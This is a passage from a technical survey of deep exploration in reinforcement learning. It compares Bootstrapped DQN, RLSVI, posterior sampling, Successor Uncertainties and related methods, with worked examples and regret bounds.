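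Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) made the same comparison with neural networks in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. Their agent, Bootstrapped DQN, trains several value estimates in parallel and follows one of them, picked at random, for a whole episode. A variant they call Thompson DQN picks again at every step. They ran both agents on chains of different lengths with the best reward at the far end, using three seeds per length and up to 2,000 episodes per run. Only Bootstrapped DQN could still learn as the chains grew longer. Three seeds is very few, but the two agents were otherwise identical and the result agrees with the arithmetic.

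### How long to keep a draw when there are no episodes

Some tasks have no natural end, and some have episodes thousands of steps long. Strens suggested drawing a new hypothesis every N steps, with N related to how many steps ahead the agent is likely to need to plan. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) similarly recommends an artificial episode length, and notes that changing the length during learning seems to work in practice but is hard to justify with a proof.

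*Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) has an even simpler rule, in which the agent draws a new policy at each step with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A draw lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is roughly how far ahead the agent looks. On the 20-state path, once an agent with γ = 0.99 has set out, it makes all 19 moves on the same draw 83% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this falls to 15%. Regret per step shrinks to zero if γ rises over time, but not if γ is fixed.

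The 2016 paper also suggests drawing at every step but acting on a running average, which weights the previous average by γ and the new draw by 1 − γ. This average changes slowly, but its variance is only (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times that of a single draw, because independent draws cancel when averaged, just as new noise in each pass of RLSVI does. With γ = 0.99, the averaged Z has a standard deviation of 0.07 and exceeds 0.2 only 0.24% of the time, so the agent would hardly ever set out. A designer would have to increase the noise in each draw to compensate.

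A draw can also last too long, because an agent that keeps one for a thousand steps will still act on it after observations have shown it to be wrong. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes both problems in a neural network whose training also uses the drawn weights. Frequent draws make the training signal noisy, and very rare ones remove the random exploration. The paper uses an interval of about the length of an Atari game. For shorter tasks, it suggests drawing a second set of weights more often and using it only to choose actions.

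### Correct variances are not enough

An agent can fail even if it keeps its draw for the whole episode. The uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) gives "on, on, try" the correct variance of 1 in each of the three states. But O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent chooses actions by adding separate random noise for each action in each state, so it also reaches C in only 19% of episodes.

*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) generalizes this, arguing that propagating uncertainty is neither sufficient nor necessary for posterior sampling. In the paper, uncertainty is propagated if, for a given policy, the mean and variance of every Q-value are exactly those implied by the agent's beliefs about the environment.

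The test problem is a binary tree in which the agent has to go "up" L times in a row. Going "down" ends the episode with no reward, and the only reward, 1, comes after the last move up. Each state has its own random assignment of the two actions to "up" and "down", as in Deep Sea. An agent that picks actions at random succeeds with probability 2^-L per episode, about one in a million for L = 20.

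Proposition 1 in their paper says that some samplers can do no better than this, however good their variances are. It makes three assumptions about the sampled Q-values:

- The values of different state-action pairs are independent.
- Each value has a symmetric distribution, such as the normal.
- All actions in the same state have the same centre, although their variances may differ.

Under these assumptions, the agent follows any given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2^-L.

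The proof starts with the draws in which a given action has the highest value in its state. Reflecting these draws around the common centre gives equally likely draws in which the action has the lowest value. The action cannot have both the highest and the lowest value in the same draw, so each event has a probability of at most one half. Draws in different states are independent, so the probability that L given actions, one in each of L states, all have the highest value is at most 2^-L.

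The argument does not depend on the variances. Suppose the agent has learned the labels in the tree and has seen only zeros so far, but is still equally uncertain about the reward of every state-action pair, with variance ν. For a policy that goes up half the time, the UBE gives "down" a variance of ν and "up", far from the end, a variance of almost 3ν. The larger variance for "up" is correct, because there is more to discover above. An optimist that adds a multiple of the standard deviation goes up every time. A sampler with independent noise goes up half the time, because a larger variance makes both very low and very high draws more likely.

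The agent has to keep its draw of the values for the whole episode, and the draw also has to be coherent from one state to the next. Drawing all the values before the episode and keeping them isn't enough, because the agent visits each state in the tree at most once, so the values it uses are independent either way.

### Where the argument applies

Proposition 1 applies only to agents that act on random draws. Janz and colleagues call propagation desirable for agents that use upper estimates, because those estimates depend only on the mean and variance.

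It also needs the actions in a state to have equal averages, which is true in the tree until the agent finds the reward. If the agent finds rewards along the way, the averages differ and can guide it further. This is probably why an agent that uses the UBE with independent noise can still do well in many Atari games. Where penalties make the right action look worse, as in Deep Sea, the probability of choosing it falls below one half.

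Optimistic starting values also break the symmetry. If every Q-value in a table starts at 1, the value of "down" falls towards 0 as the agent tries it, while "up" keeps its high value as long as something above is untried. The agent then goes up more than half the time. Janz and colleagues reply that neural networks can quickly lose this optimism, because overlapping features let the result of one state-action pair lower the estimates for untried ones. They add that most neural network methods of the time did not use optimistic starting values. Both objections concern neural networks, so the remedy still works in a table.

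### Nor do the variances have to be right

Proposition 2 states that whenever the beliefs leave some uncertainty, some distribution of Q-values has the wrong variances but still makes the agent explore exactly as posterior sampling would.

The simplest way to see this is to draw Q-values correctly and then double all of them. The best action in every state is still the best, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but every variance is four times too large. (The published proof takes a different route that doesn't quite work. It matches the probability of each action state by state, using independent draws, and so loses the connection between states that Proposition 1 shows to be essential. Scaling the correct draws avoids the problem, so the proposition still holds.)

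Proposition 2 is a weaker result than "not necessary" suggests. The agent can multiply whole draws by a constant without changing its behaviour, but it can't do the same by widening the spread around unchanged averages. In the three-state example, doubling only the standard deviation of Z raises the share of episodes in which the agent sets out from 42% to 46%. The behaviour the agent has to match also still comes from values carried backward. The proposition shows that the variances can be the wrong size, but not that an agent can ignore its uncertainty about the last decision when it makes the first.

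### What the states have to share

A draw is coherent if it samples one value for each unknown and uses that value in every Q-value that depends on the unknown. In the three-state example, an agent that keeps its Z has a coherent draw, so it never turns back once it has set out. With independent draws, the agent turns back in B more than half the time, even though each draw on its own has the right distribution.

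Even partial sharing helps a great deal. Suppose the sampled advantage of "up" over "down" in each of 20 states is C + e, where C is common to all states and e is drawn separately for each state. All these draws are independent and normal, with mean 0 and the same variance. The agent goes up everywhere if C is larger than all 20 values of −e. Since these 21 numbers are independent and have the same distribution, C is the largest with probability 1/21. Without C, the agent would go up everywhere with a probability of about one in a million.

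The correlation between Q-values in different states also has to reflect where the actions lead. Bayesian Deep Q-Networks (BDQN) compute each Q-value as φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is a vector of state features from a neural network and w is a vector of random weights for that action. All states use the same weights, so their Q-values are correlated. As a result, action 1 tends to look good in many states at once, but in the binary tree action 1 means "up" in some states and "down" in others. Janz and colleagues found that BDQN did no better there than random actions.

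If action 1 always means "up", the same method looks excellent. With a single positive feature, the agent chooses the action with the larger weight in every state, so it goes up all the way with probability one half, however long the path is. Janz and colleagues therefore consider environments where each action has the same effect in every state poor tests of exploration. They list the 2016 experiments with Bootstrapped DQN among those that did not randomize the actions. The comparison with Thompson DQN still shows that keeping one draw for a whole episode helps, but the chains may have made Bootstrapped DQN look better than it was.

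### Successor Uncertainties: one reward vector for all states

To obtain coherent draws without a separate network for each one, Janz and colleagues place all the randomness in the rewards. Each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a), and its average reward is φ(s, a)·w for some unknown weights w. The agent also learns the successor features ψ(s, a), the total discounted features it expects to collect from that pair onward:

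ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′, a′)]

This is a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so ordinary updates can learn it. Multiplying both sides by w gives the usual equation for Q-values, so Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w. The algorithm, Successor Uncertainties, has four steps:

1. Fit w to the observed rewards by Bayesian linear regression, which gives a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ.
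2. Update the successor features from recorded transitions.
3. Before the episode, draw one w from this distribution.
4. In every state of the episode, take the action with the largest ψ(s, a)·w.

Two Q-values with successor features ψ₁ and ψ₂ then have covariance ψ₁ᵀΣψ₂. In a table, each state-action pair has its own feature, so the covariance is large when both paths pass through the same little-known pairs. In the three-state example under the policy "on, on, try", the successor features of "on" in A count one visit to each of "on" in A, "on" in B and "try". If the agent draws a reward of 1.30 for "try", all three Q-values match those the sampling agent gets when it draws Z = 1.30.

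However, ψ depends on the policy the agent will follow, which the agent does not know in advance. Janz and colleagues compute ψ for the average of the policies that earlier draws produced. That average policy takes "try" in C only half the time, so the sampled value of "on" in B is 0.5Z − 0.1, which is positive when Z is above 0.2. The average policy thus goes on from B 42% of the time, and the value of "on" in A becomes 0.21Z − 0.14. The agent now sets out only when Z is above 0.68, which happens in 25% of episodes instead of 42%.

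On the 20-state path, with everything but the last action known exactly, the same calculation gives a much worse result. Six moves from the end, the agent needs a Z of about 4.2, and from the start it would almost never set out. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference policy may not capture the uncertainty well. This weakness doesn't show up in the binary tree because the tree has no penalties, so any positive Z is enough at any distance.

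### The tree experiment

Janz and colleagues ran each method on binary trees of increasing size, with five seeds and at most 5,000 episodes per run. The UBE and BDQN failed to beat random actions, and changing their settings made no difference. Successor Uncertainties and Bootstrapped DQN both solved large trees, but Bootstrapped DQN needed 250 gradient steps per episode to get close to the performance that Successor Uncertainties reached with 10.

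The theory predicts the failure of the UBE more precisely than the success of Successor Uncertainties. Janz and colleagues prove that an agent that has gone up so far is more likely to go up again than down, and the probability that this result holds approaches 1 as the number of visits to the state grows. The proof assumes a tabular setting, random exploration up to that point, and fully learned successor features. But the agent could still have only a 51% chance of going up at each step, in which case it would go up twenty times in a row about once in 700,000 episodes. The evidence that the correlation is strong enough therefore comes mainly from the experiment.

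They also tested the method on Deep Sea without the bomb and with deterministic moves, up to a grid size of 160, where they ran out of memory. The learning time grew roughly as N^2.5. Their fitted curve gives about 2,000 episodes for N = 50, far more than the 50 an optimistic agent needs in theory but far fewer than 2^50. They took the N³ growth rate for Bootstrapped DQN with random prior functions from earlier published results. The penalties in Deep Sea are only about 0.00006 each at N = 160. With the noise setting they used, the sampled reward of a state-action pair still has a standard deviation of about 0.01 after a hundred visits, so the penalties hardly affect the agent's choices.

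The other weakness of Successor Uncertainties is that it treats observed transition frequencies as the true probabilities and is uncertain only about rewards. If a move has failed in every try so far, the agent's value estimate leaves out whatever a success would lead to, as it does in other agents that estimate probabilities by simple counting. No draw of w can then make the move attractive. Janz and colleagues warn that the method can therefore underestimate uncertainty, which becomes a serious problem in versions of Deep Sea where moves sometimes fail.

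### Choosing at random in every state, with a bias

An agent can also choose at random in every state and still explore deeply, provided that the uncertainty ahead shifts the odds. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, describes an agent that counts uncertainty as value. It computes two quantities backward from the end:

K(s, a) = r + σ²/(2τ) + Σ P̄(s′) J(s′)

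J(s) = τ log Σ exp(K(s, a)/τ)

Here r is the average reward, σ² measures the local uncertainty, P̄(s′) is the average probability of moving to s′, and τ is a temperature. The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. J is zero after the episode ends. In each state, the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(K(s, a)/τ).

This looks like Boltzmann exploration, but K already includes the uncertainty about all later steps. The bonus is also proportional to the variance instead of the standard deviation, which avoids the overstatement on paths with many independent unknowns. J is meant to be an upper bound on the best achievable value, and a tighter bound wastes less exploration, so the agent chooses the τ that minimizes J at the start.

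In the three-state example, the best τ is about 0.53. The agent sets out in 85% of episodes and takes "try" in 61%. On the 20-state path with a total penalty of 0.2, τ falls to about 0.38, and the agent still takes "try" in 57% of episodes, although it makes a separate random choice in each state. Proposition 1 does not apply because the bonus from the last state raises the value of "on" all along the path. The averages therefore keep the agent on the path, as a shared draw does in posterior sampling, and it goes on with about 97% probability in each state.

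O'Donoghue gives further reasons to prefer this to posterior sampling. The policy changes slowly as data come in, which suits gradient training, and modified versions can handle constraints and several agents, which he says posterior sampling cannot. Entropy regularization, a common technique that rewards a policy for staying random, is not enough on its own for deep exploration. Without the term σ²/(2τ), the agent in the three-state example would have no reason to choose the path towards "try" over stopping.

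## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

In the hand-worked examples, an agent that keeps one coherent draw for a whole episode explores well. A regret bound extends this result to all environments of a given size, or at least to the average over many. Let S be the number of states at each step, A the number of actions, H the horizon and K the number of episodes, so the agent takes T = HK steps in total. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and "of order" ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

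### Optimism that survives sums and maxima

The first proof for RLSVI relies on stochastic optimism. A random variable X is stochastically optimistic relative to another, Y, when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing convex function u. Osband and colleagues explain that X is then larger and noisier than Y, so anyone who likes risk would rather receive X. If both variables are normal, the relation holds exactly when X's mean and variance are each at least as high as Y's.

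If X₁ and X₂ are independent, Y₁ and Y₂ are independent, and each X is stochastically optimistic for the matching Y, then X₁ + X₂ is stochastically optimistic for Y₁ + Y₂. For any increasing convex function u and any fixed value c of X₂, u(x + c) is also increasing and convex in x, so replacing X₁ with Y₁ cannot raise the average of u. The same argument applies to then replacing X₂ with Y₂. Likewise, max(X₁, X₂) is stochastically optimistic for max(Y₁, Y₂), because u(max(x, c)) is also increasing and convex in x.

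The Bellman update passes stochastic optimism back from each step to the one before because it contains only maxima over actions and weighted sums over next states. A minimum would not always preserve optimism. For example, a standard normal Z is stochastically optimistic for the constant 0, but min(0, Z) averages −0.40, which is less than min(0, 0) = 0.

### From the last decision to the first

Consider a single update, and treat the values of the next states as known. The agent is then unsure only about the reward and the transition probabilities. Suppose its belief about these is a Dirichlet distribution whose starting counts add up to β. RLSVI doesn't use that belief directly. After n tries, it draws the Q-value from a normal distribution with

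mean (βθ̄ + n · observed average) / (β + n) and variance v / (β + n)

where θ̄ is the prior mean, v is the noise variance, and the prior variance is v/β.

Osband and colleagues prove that this draw is stochastically optimistic for the Dirichlet belief if three conditions hold. The draw's mean must be at least as high as the belief's, its variance must be at least 3D²/(β + n), where D is the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, and β + n must be at least 3. An outcome is the reward plus the next state's value, so it lies between 0 and H. Setting θ̄ = H and v = 3H² therefore always satisfies the conditions on the mean and variance.

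With H = 4, β = 3 and nine tries whose outcomes average 2, RLSVI draws from a normal distribution with mean (12 + 18)/12 = 2.5 and standard deviation 2. If the agent's prior mean is also 2, its posterior has mean 2 and a standard deviation of at most 0.55.

The rest of the proof works backward from the last decision by induction. At the last decision there are no later values, so the single-update result applies directly. At every step, the true values are random too, because the agent doesn't know the environment. If RLSVI's sampled values at some step are optimistic for the true values, then an RLSVI update of the sampled values is optimistic for an RLSVI update of the true values, because updates preserve optimism. By the single-update result, an RLSVI update of the true values is optimistic for the true update. After H updates, the sampled values at the first decision are therefore optimistic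 for the true ones.

(The published induction has a small gap. It compares the values one entry at a time and assumes that the entries are independent, but two actions that lead to the same unknown have correlated values. This matters because the maximum of two independent standard normal draws averages 0.56, while the maximum of two identical ones averages 0. Comparing whole tables of values, with functions u that are increasing and convex in all entries together, closes the gap without changing the result.)

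### Where the regret comes from

For any agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, the regret of one episode is exactly

[ V*(start) − V̂(start) ] + E[ sum over the steps taken of ( Q(s, a) − r − V̂(s′) ) ]

Here V* is the best achievable value, Q is the agent's estimate and V̂ is the largest Q in a state. The first bracket is the agent's pessimism at the start, meaning how far V̂ falls below V* there. The second part sums the agent's Bellman errors along the path it takes. Each error is the amount by which a Q-value exceeds the value computed from the true expected reward and the expected V̂ of the next state.

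In the three-state example, suppose the true value of "try" is 0 and the agent draws 1.30. It then expects 1.10 at the start, so its pessimism is 0 − 1.10 = −1.10. The Bellman error is zero for both "on" moves and 1.30 for "try". Adding the pessimism and the Bellman errors gives −1.10 + 1.30 = 0.20, which is the penalty for a useless trip.

Now suppose the true value is 0.5 and the agent draws −0.80. It stops in A and misses a return of 0.3. The Bellman error of "stop" is zero, so all of the regret comes from pessimism. The agent also learns nothing, whereas in the first case it observed another result of "try".

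A large Bellman error tends to shrink, because it can arise only at state-action pairs the agent visits, and each visit adds data there. Pessimism may persist, because the agent may never try an action whose value it underestimates. Stochastic optimism makes the pessimism term zero or negative on average, which leaves only the Bellman error to bound.

That error is mostly the noise RLSVI adds, which has a standard deviation of about √(v/n) after n tries. Summing 1/√n over the first N tries of one state-action pair gives at most 2√N. The agent makes HK visits across HSA pairs, counting each step separately, and the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives 2H√(SAK). The agent also tends to choose pairs with high draws, which multiplies the total by at most √(2 log(SA)). Multiplying by √v = H√3 then gives 2H²√(6SAK log(SA)).

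### The theorem for RLSVI and its conditions

Theorem 1 of Osband and colleagues bounds the Bayesian regret of RLSVI, with a main term of order H²√(SAK). (They write |X| for S and L for K.) Another term, of order βH³SA, covers the early episodes, when the prior still outweighs the data. The number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret per episode grows in proportion to S. Learning all the transition probabilities would take data in proportion to S², so for large S the agent acts nearly optimally before it has learned them all.

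The first condition is that values are stored in a table, with a separate entry for every state-action pair at every step of the episode. This keeps the unknowns independent and means that nothing the agent sees early in an episode changes its beliefs about later steps. If pairs share features, one observation changes many values together, and the proof no longer applies.

The proof also assumes that the environment is drawn from a Dirichlet prior, independently for each state-action pair, with rewards of 0 or 1. This prior lets the proof compare RLSVI's noise with a correct belief. The bound holds only on average over the prior, so it guarantees nothing about an environment that the prior makes very unlikely, such as Deep Sea. Moves in Deep Sea never fail, and a Dirichlet prior that gives every next state some weight assigns such an environment probability zero.

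The noise variance of 3H² keeps the draws at least as spread out as the belief, even when outcomes range from 0 to H. With less noise, the sampled values can again be too low on average, as happened to the agent with v = 0.01 that opened the chest once, got an unlucky result and practically never went back.

The proof relies on the prior mean of H for actions the agent has hardly tried. When n = 0, the mean of the draw is θ̄, and the proof requires it to be at least as high as the mean of the agent's belief about the action's value. If θ̄ is 0, the proof fails at the first untried action that the agent expects to be worth more than 0. The agent may still explore well, as it did in the Deep Sea runs with a prior mean of 0.

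The bound's constants are too large to predict anything on a small problem. Total regret can never exceed HK. With β = 3 and an environment the size of the N = 10 Deep Sea grid (ten decisions, ten states per step and two actions), the bound stays above HK until the agent has completed about 2.1 million episodes. Random actions open the chest in that grid after 1,024 episodes on average. The theorem is useful because its bound grows polynomially in H and S, while the learning time of dithering can grow exponentially.

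### Guarantees for every environment

Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, raised the concern that hard environments may be extremely rare under the Dirichlet prior, and proved a regret bound for RLSVI that needs no prior over environments. The proof uses a minimum chance of optimism in place of optimism on average. In every episode, unless the agent has badly misjudged the environment, its sampled value at the start has at least a Φ(−1) chance, about 0.16, of matching or exceeding the best achievable value.

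This requires a lot of noise. Suppose the best path has ten steps and the agent's estimate is 0.1 too low at each, so the whole path looks worse than it is by 1. If RLSVI adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step, the total noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 and makes up the shortfall about once in 1,300 episodes. Raising the standard deviation at each step to 0.32 raises the total to 1, which makes the agent optimistic in 16% of episodes.

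The noise variance at each step must therefore be ten times the squared error, because there are ten steps. When moves are random, the path can pass through any of S states at each of H steps, so Russo uses a factor of HS. This makes the noise variance of order SH³. With ten states, two actions and ten decisions, it is about 30,000 in the first episode, compared with 300 in Theorem 1.

In at least 16% of draws, the sampled value is at least as high as the best achievable value, which limits how far the average sampled value can fall below the best achievable value. If that gap is a, the sampled value is at least a above its own average in at least 16% of draws. The average upward fluctuation is therefore at least 0.16a, so a is at most 6.3 times that fluctuation, which shrinks as data accumulate. Russo's final bound is of order H³√(S³AK), and Russo conjectures that the extra factor of S is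 an artefact of the proof.

Single Seed Randomization (SSR), described in *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2021), avoids the extra noise by drawing one standard normal number per episode and multiplying it by the size of the uncertainty at each state-action pair. All the noise in an episode then has the same sign, so it cannot cancel. In the ten-step example, noise of 0.1 per step adds up to 1, which is enough for optimism in 16% of episodes.

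With noise based on the variance of the next state's value, the regret of SSR is of order √(H³SAK). This matches the known lower bound, so no algorithm can guarantee lower regret in every environment, except by logarithmic factors. The result holds only once the number of steps T exceeds order H⁶S³A. For an environment as large as the N = 10 grid, that is 2 billion steps, or 200 million episodes, before including logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues report that SSR clearly outperformed RLSVI in simulations on Deep Sea.

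However, SSR loses part of what made RLSVI attractive. Because one random number scales all the noise, the standard deviations along a path add up, just as bonuses do. On the chain of ten independent unknown rewards, this makes the standard deviation of the sampled value 3.2 times too large. SSR is in effect a bonus method with a random multiplier, which is negative in half of all episodes. Sharing the noise helps in the worst-case proof because errors might all point the same way, and independent noise protects poorly against that. The result does not settle Russo's conjecture, which concerns independent noise.

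*Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) stays closer to the original algorithm. It adds a warm-up phase and clips the sampled values, which lowers the bound to order H²S√(AT).

### Posterior sampling with Q-learning

Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, prove a bound for an agent that never refits its estimates to stored data. For each state-action pair, the agent keeps a normal distribution over the pair's value, with the ordinary Q-learning estimate as its mean and 64H³/(n + 1) as its variance. In every state, it draws one value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw.

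According to Janz and colleagues' Proposition 1, drawing new value samples in every state should ruin deep exploration if all actions in a state have equal averages. In this agent, however, the averages themselves are optimistic. All estimates start at H. In each update, the agent picks the action with the highest average in the next state, draws J samples of its value and uses the largest as its target. With ten states, two actions, ten decisions, 1,000 episodes and a 5% chance of failure, J is about 105.

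The plain version would use a single draw per action in the target, as in ordinary posterior sampling. Agrawal and colleagues explain why they could not prove a bound for it. If a draw at the last step is optimistic with probability p, a draw one step earlier is reliably optimistic only if both draws are optimistic, which has probability p². Over ten steps with p = 0.16, the guaranteed chance falls to about one in a hundred million. If the target uses the highest of J draws everywhere, each step needs more noise to outweigh the errors of the step after it. With J = 2, the possible error grows by a factor of √(2¹⁰) = 32 over ten steps.

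The compromise version uses one draw to choose actions and many draws only to compute the target. Its regret bound is of order H²√(SAT). In the experiments, the plain version, which the proof doesn't cover, did better than the compromise, and both beat Q-learning with bonuses.

The table converts these bounds to episodes. The last column shows how far each is above the lower bound when H and S are both 10.

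| Method | Regret, up to logarithms | Guarantee | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSVI (Osband and colleagues) | H²√(SAK) | average over a Dirichlet prior | not comparable |
| RLSVI (Russo) | H³√(S³AK) | every environment | 316 |
| RLSVI with clipping and warm-up | √(H⁵S²AK) | every environment | 32 |
| SSR (Xiong and colleagues) | √(H³SAK) | every environment, for very large T | 1 |
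| Q-learning with posterior sampling (Agrawal and colleagues) | √(H⁵SAK) | every environment | 10 |
| Q-learning with variance-based bonuses | H²√(SAK) | every environment | 3.2 |
| Best bonus methods | √(H³SAK) | every environment, for very large T | 1 |
| Lower bound | √(H³SAK) | some environment, for any algorithm | 1 |

The first row has no multiple because the lower bound concerns the worst environment, while Theorem 1 concerns an average. Agrawal and colleagues list Russo's bound as larger by √H because Russo counts episodes and they count steps. These ratios compare guarantees, and the methods can rank differently in actual performance. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* points out that, in the tabular setting, RLSVI differs from the bonus method UCBVI mainly in that it adds random noise to the estimated rewards instead of a bonus. Bonuses are easier to analyse because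 they make the estimates optimistic in nearly every episode.

### When values depend on features

RLSVI's main advantage is that it also works with features, but its guarantees are weaker there. *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2019) gives the first high-probability regret bound for a modified RLSVI with function approximation. With d features and H decisions, this bound is √(dH) times that of a comparable optimistic method, or about 14 times for 20 features and ten decisions. Jin, Wang and colleagues had proved regret of order √(d³H³T) for such an optimistic method, so the extra factor would bring this to d²H²√T. The 2019 paper leaves open whether the extra factor is unavoidable for posterior sampling or the proofs are just not tight enough.

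Agrawal and colleagues list a 2021 posterior sampling method that goes beyond linear features and has a regret bound but is computationally intractable. None of these results covers a neural network whose features change during training.

### Guarantees for one particular environment

A regret bound that holds in every environment has to allow for the hardest one. In a fixed environment, a good algorithm's regret eventually grows with the logarithm of K instead of with √K, at a rate that depends on how hard it is to distinguish that environment from others with a different best policy. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026) prove a logarithmic bound of this kind for a variant of PSRL in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*.

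Before each episode, their agent draws a model and computes its best policy. If that policy is also optimal in the model estimated from the data, the agent exploits. Otherwise it explores by following a fixed random policy π₀. For large K, regret divided by log K is at most the largest value of

(reward lost per exploring episode) / (information gained per exploring episode)

over all environments that the agent could still confuse with the true one. The proof requires a unique best policy, and π₀ must have some chance of trying every reachable state-action pair.

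This method uses posterior sampling to decide when to explore but not where to go. If the exploration policy π₀ picks actions uniformly at random on a grid like Deep Sea, it reaches the chest with probability 2^-N, so the information gained about the chest per episode can be exponentially small. The constant multiplying the logarithmic growth is then enormous. Boone and colleagues leave the choice of a good exploration policy as the main open problem.

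*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* gives a worst-case guarantee for PSRL. Another paper from the same year states that no worst-case bound is known for plain PSRL, so either that statement is out of date or it refers to a narrower version of the algorithm.

### What happened on Deep Sea

Osband and colleagues ran RLSVI, PSRL and the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 on the grid with N = 10, using five seeds with treasure and five with a bomb for each algorithm. PSRL had the lowest regret, followed by RLSVI and then UCRL2.

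RLSVI's settings in this comparison differed from those in Theorem 1. Its noise variance was H²/25, 75 times smaller than the theorem requires, and its prior mean was 0. The competitors also had an advantage over their published versions. Besides the tenfold counting of transitions, UCRL2 used margins of error ten times smaller than its proof requires. The comparison therefore shows how tuned versions perform, and none of the proofs applies directly to them.

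The paper defines the learning time as the first episode at which average regret per episode is at most 0.5. If regret after K episodes is √(BK), the average falls to 0.5 at K = 4B, so the learning time should grow in proportion to B. In Deep Sea, H and S are both N, so the bound of order H²√(SAK) suggests a learning time of order N⁵. The paper gives N⁷ for UCRL2, although elsewhere it states a UCRL2 bound that is smaller by a factor of √H, which would mean N⁶. The measured times largely agreed with these rates. PSRL's best known bound also suggested N⁵, but its learning time grew more slowly, which supports the suspicion that the bound is loose.

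A further experiment replaced the table with M random features per row of the grid, chosen so that some weighted sum of them gave exactly the right values whether the chest held treasure or a bomb. With N = 50 and M = 50, regret per episode fell towards zero in far fewer than the 10¹⁵ episodes that dithering needs just to reach the chest. For a fixed M, the learning time grew roughly as N². It grew in proportion to M up to about M = 2N and much more slowly after that. A row has at most 2N state-action pairs, so features beyond that number add nothing that a table could not represent.

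The improvement from N⁵ to N² can't all be attributed to generalization through the features, because the noise variance also differed between the two sets of runs. It grew with the grid in the tabular runs and was 100 at N = 50, but it was 0.01 at every size in the runs with features. Less noise speeds up learning when rewards are deterministic.

In those runs, some set of weights on the features was also guaranteed to give the right values. The runs with feature errors on the N = 20 grid removed this guarantee. They lasted 5,000 episodes, with 20 seeds per error size. RLSVI failed when the errors were large and the features few, because there may then be no weights that give the right values, however much it explores.

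## Putting it into a neural network

An agent that learns from screen images can't keep a table of values, and it rarely has ready-made features that fit the problem, so it needs a neural network that learns its own. RLSVI refits its values before every episode, but training a network from scratch that often would take far too long. Most designs therefore start from the deep Q-network, or DQN, and change it as little as possible.

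A DQN takes a state as input and outputs a Q-value for every action. The agent stores its experience, repeatedly draws small batches of recorded transitions, and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, an older copy that the agent updates only at intervals to keep the targets steady. The standard DQN explores with epsilon-greedy. Deep exploration requires adding a representation of uncertainty and a training step that carries it backward.

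### How training can erase the uncertainty

The obvious approach is to let the network output a distribution for each value and train it on the same squared error. Suppose X is a random draw of the earlier value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and Y is an independent draw of the target, with mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′. The average squared error is

E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ′)² + σ² + σ′²

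Training can't change the target, so the error is smallest when μ = μ′ and σ = 0. The agent becomes certain about the earlier value, no matter how uncertain the later one is. Osband and colleagues proved this in 2018 and pointed out that most variational methods in reinforcement learning, which fit a simple distribution over the network's weights, used this loss.

The remedy is to tie each draw of the earlier value to the matching draw of the later one. In the three-state example, suppose an agent has four value estimates, which put the value of "try" at 1.30, 0.15, −0.65 and −0.80. If the agent computes each estimate's targets from that estimate's own values, "on" in A is worth 1.10, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.10. An agent that follows one of the four at random then sets out in a quarter of episodes. If it instead computes all the targets from the average of the four estimates, "try" is worth 0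 in every target, "on" is worth −0.10 in both A and B, and the agent never sets out.

### Bootstrapped DQN: several heads, each with its own targets

In 2016, Osband and colleagues applied this idea to DQN by adding K outputs, called heads, to a shared set of layers that process the image. Each head starts from different random weights and gives its own Q-value for every action. The agent takes these steps:

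1. Before an episode, pick one head at random and follow its highest-valued actions until the episode ends.
2. Store each transition with K flags that mark which heads may learn from it.
3. In each training step, compute a separate target for every head k, r + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′; θ⁻), from that head's own values in the target network.
4. Move each flagged head towards its own target, and adjust the shared layers using the gradients from all heads.

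If the flags are coin flips, each head trains on a different random half of the data, which approximates the bootstrap.

Step 3 carries the uncertainty backward. If one head overvalues an untried action at the end of a path, its own targets pass the high value back to the previous action, then to earlier ones until it reaches the start. A head therefore doesn't have to start out rating the right action highest in every state, which becomes exponentially less likely as the path gets longer.

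This takes time because, until the target network is refreshed, a high value in it affects only the action immediately before. A path of 50 moves therefore needs about 50 refreshes, unless shared features happen to raise the earlier values sooner.

For Atari games, Osband and colleagues used ten heads and made two compromises to save computation. They let every head learn from all the data, since the share of data per head made little difference to the scores. They also divided the gradients reaching the shared layers by K. Without this division, ten heads in effect raise the learning rate of those layers, and in some games the agent settled too early on a poor policy. Training took less than 20% longer than for DQN. Because the heads share layers, they differ less from one another than separate networks would.

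In a chain where steps to the right fail half the time, the agent's regret over 2,000 episodes was similar to that of PSRL, even though PSRL was given the true table of states. A variant that chose every action by majority vote among the heads failed to explore long chains, because voting removes the disagreement that leads the agent to unfamiliar states. But in Atari, the vote often scored higher than any single head. A builder can therefore explore with one head at a time and switch to the vote once exploration no longer matters.

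Each head controls only one episode in K, so with ten heads about 90% of its data comes from episodes that other heads controlled. Osband and colleagues (2019) warn that learning from such data can make value estimates unstable or even diverge, and that ensembles can make this problem worse than with a single network.

### Prior functions: a part that training can't change

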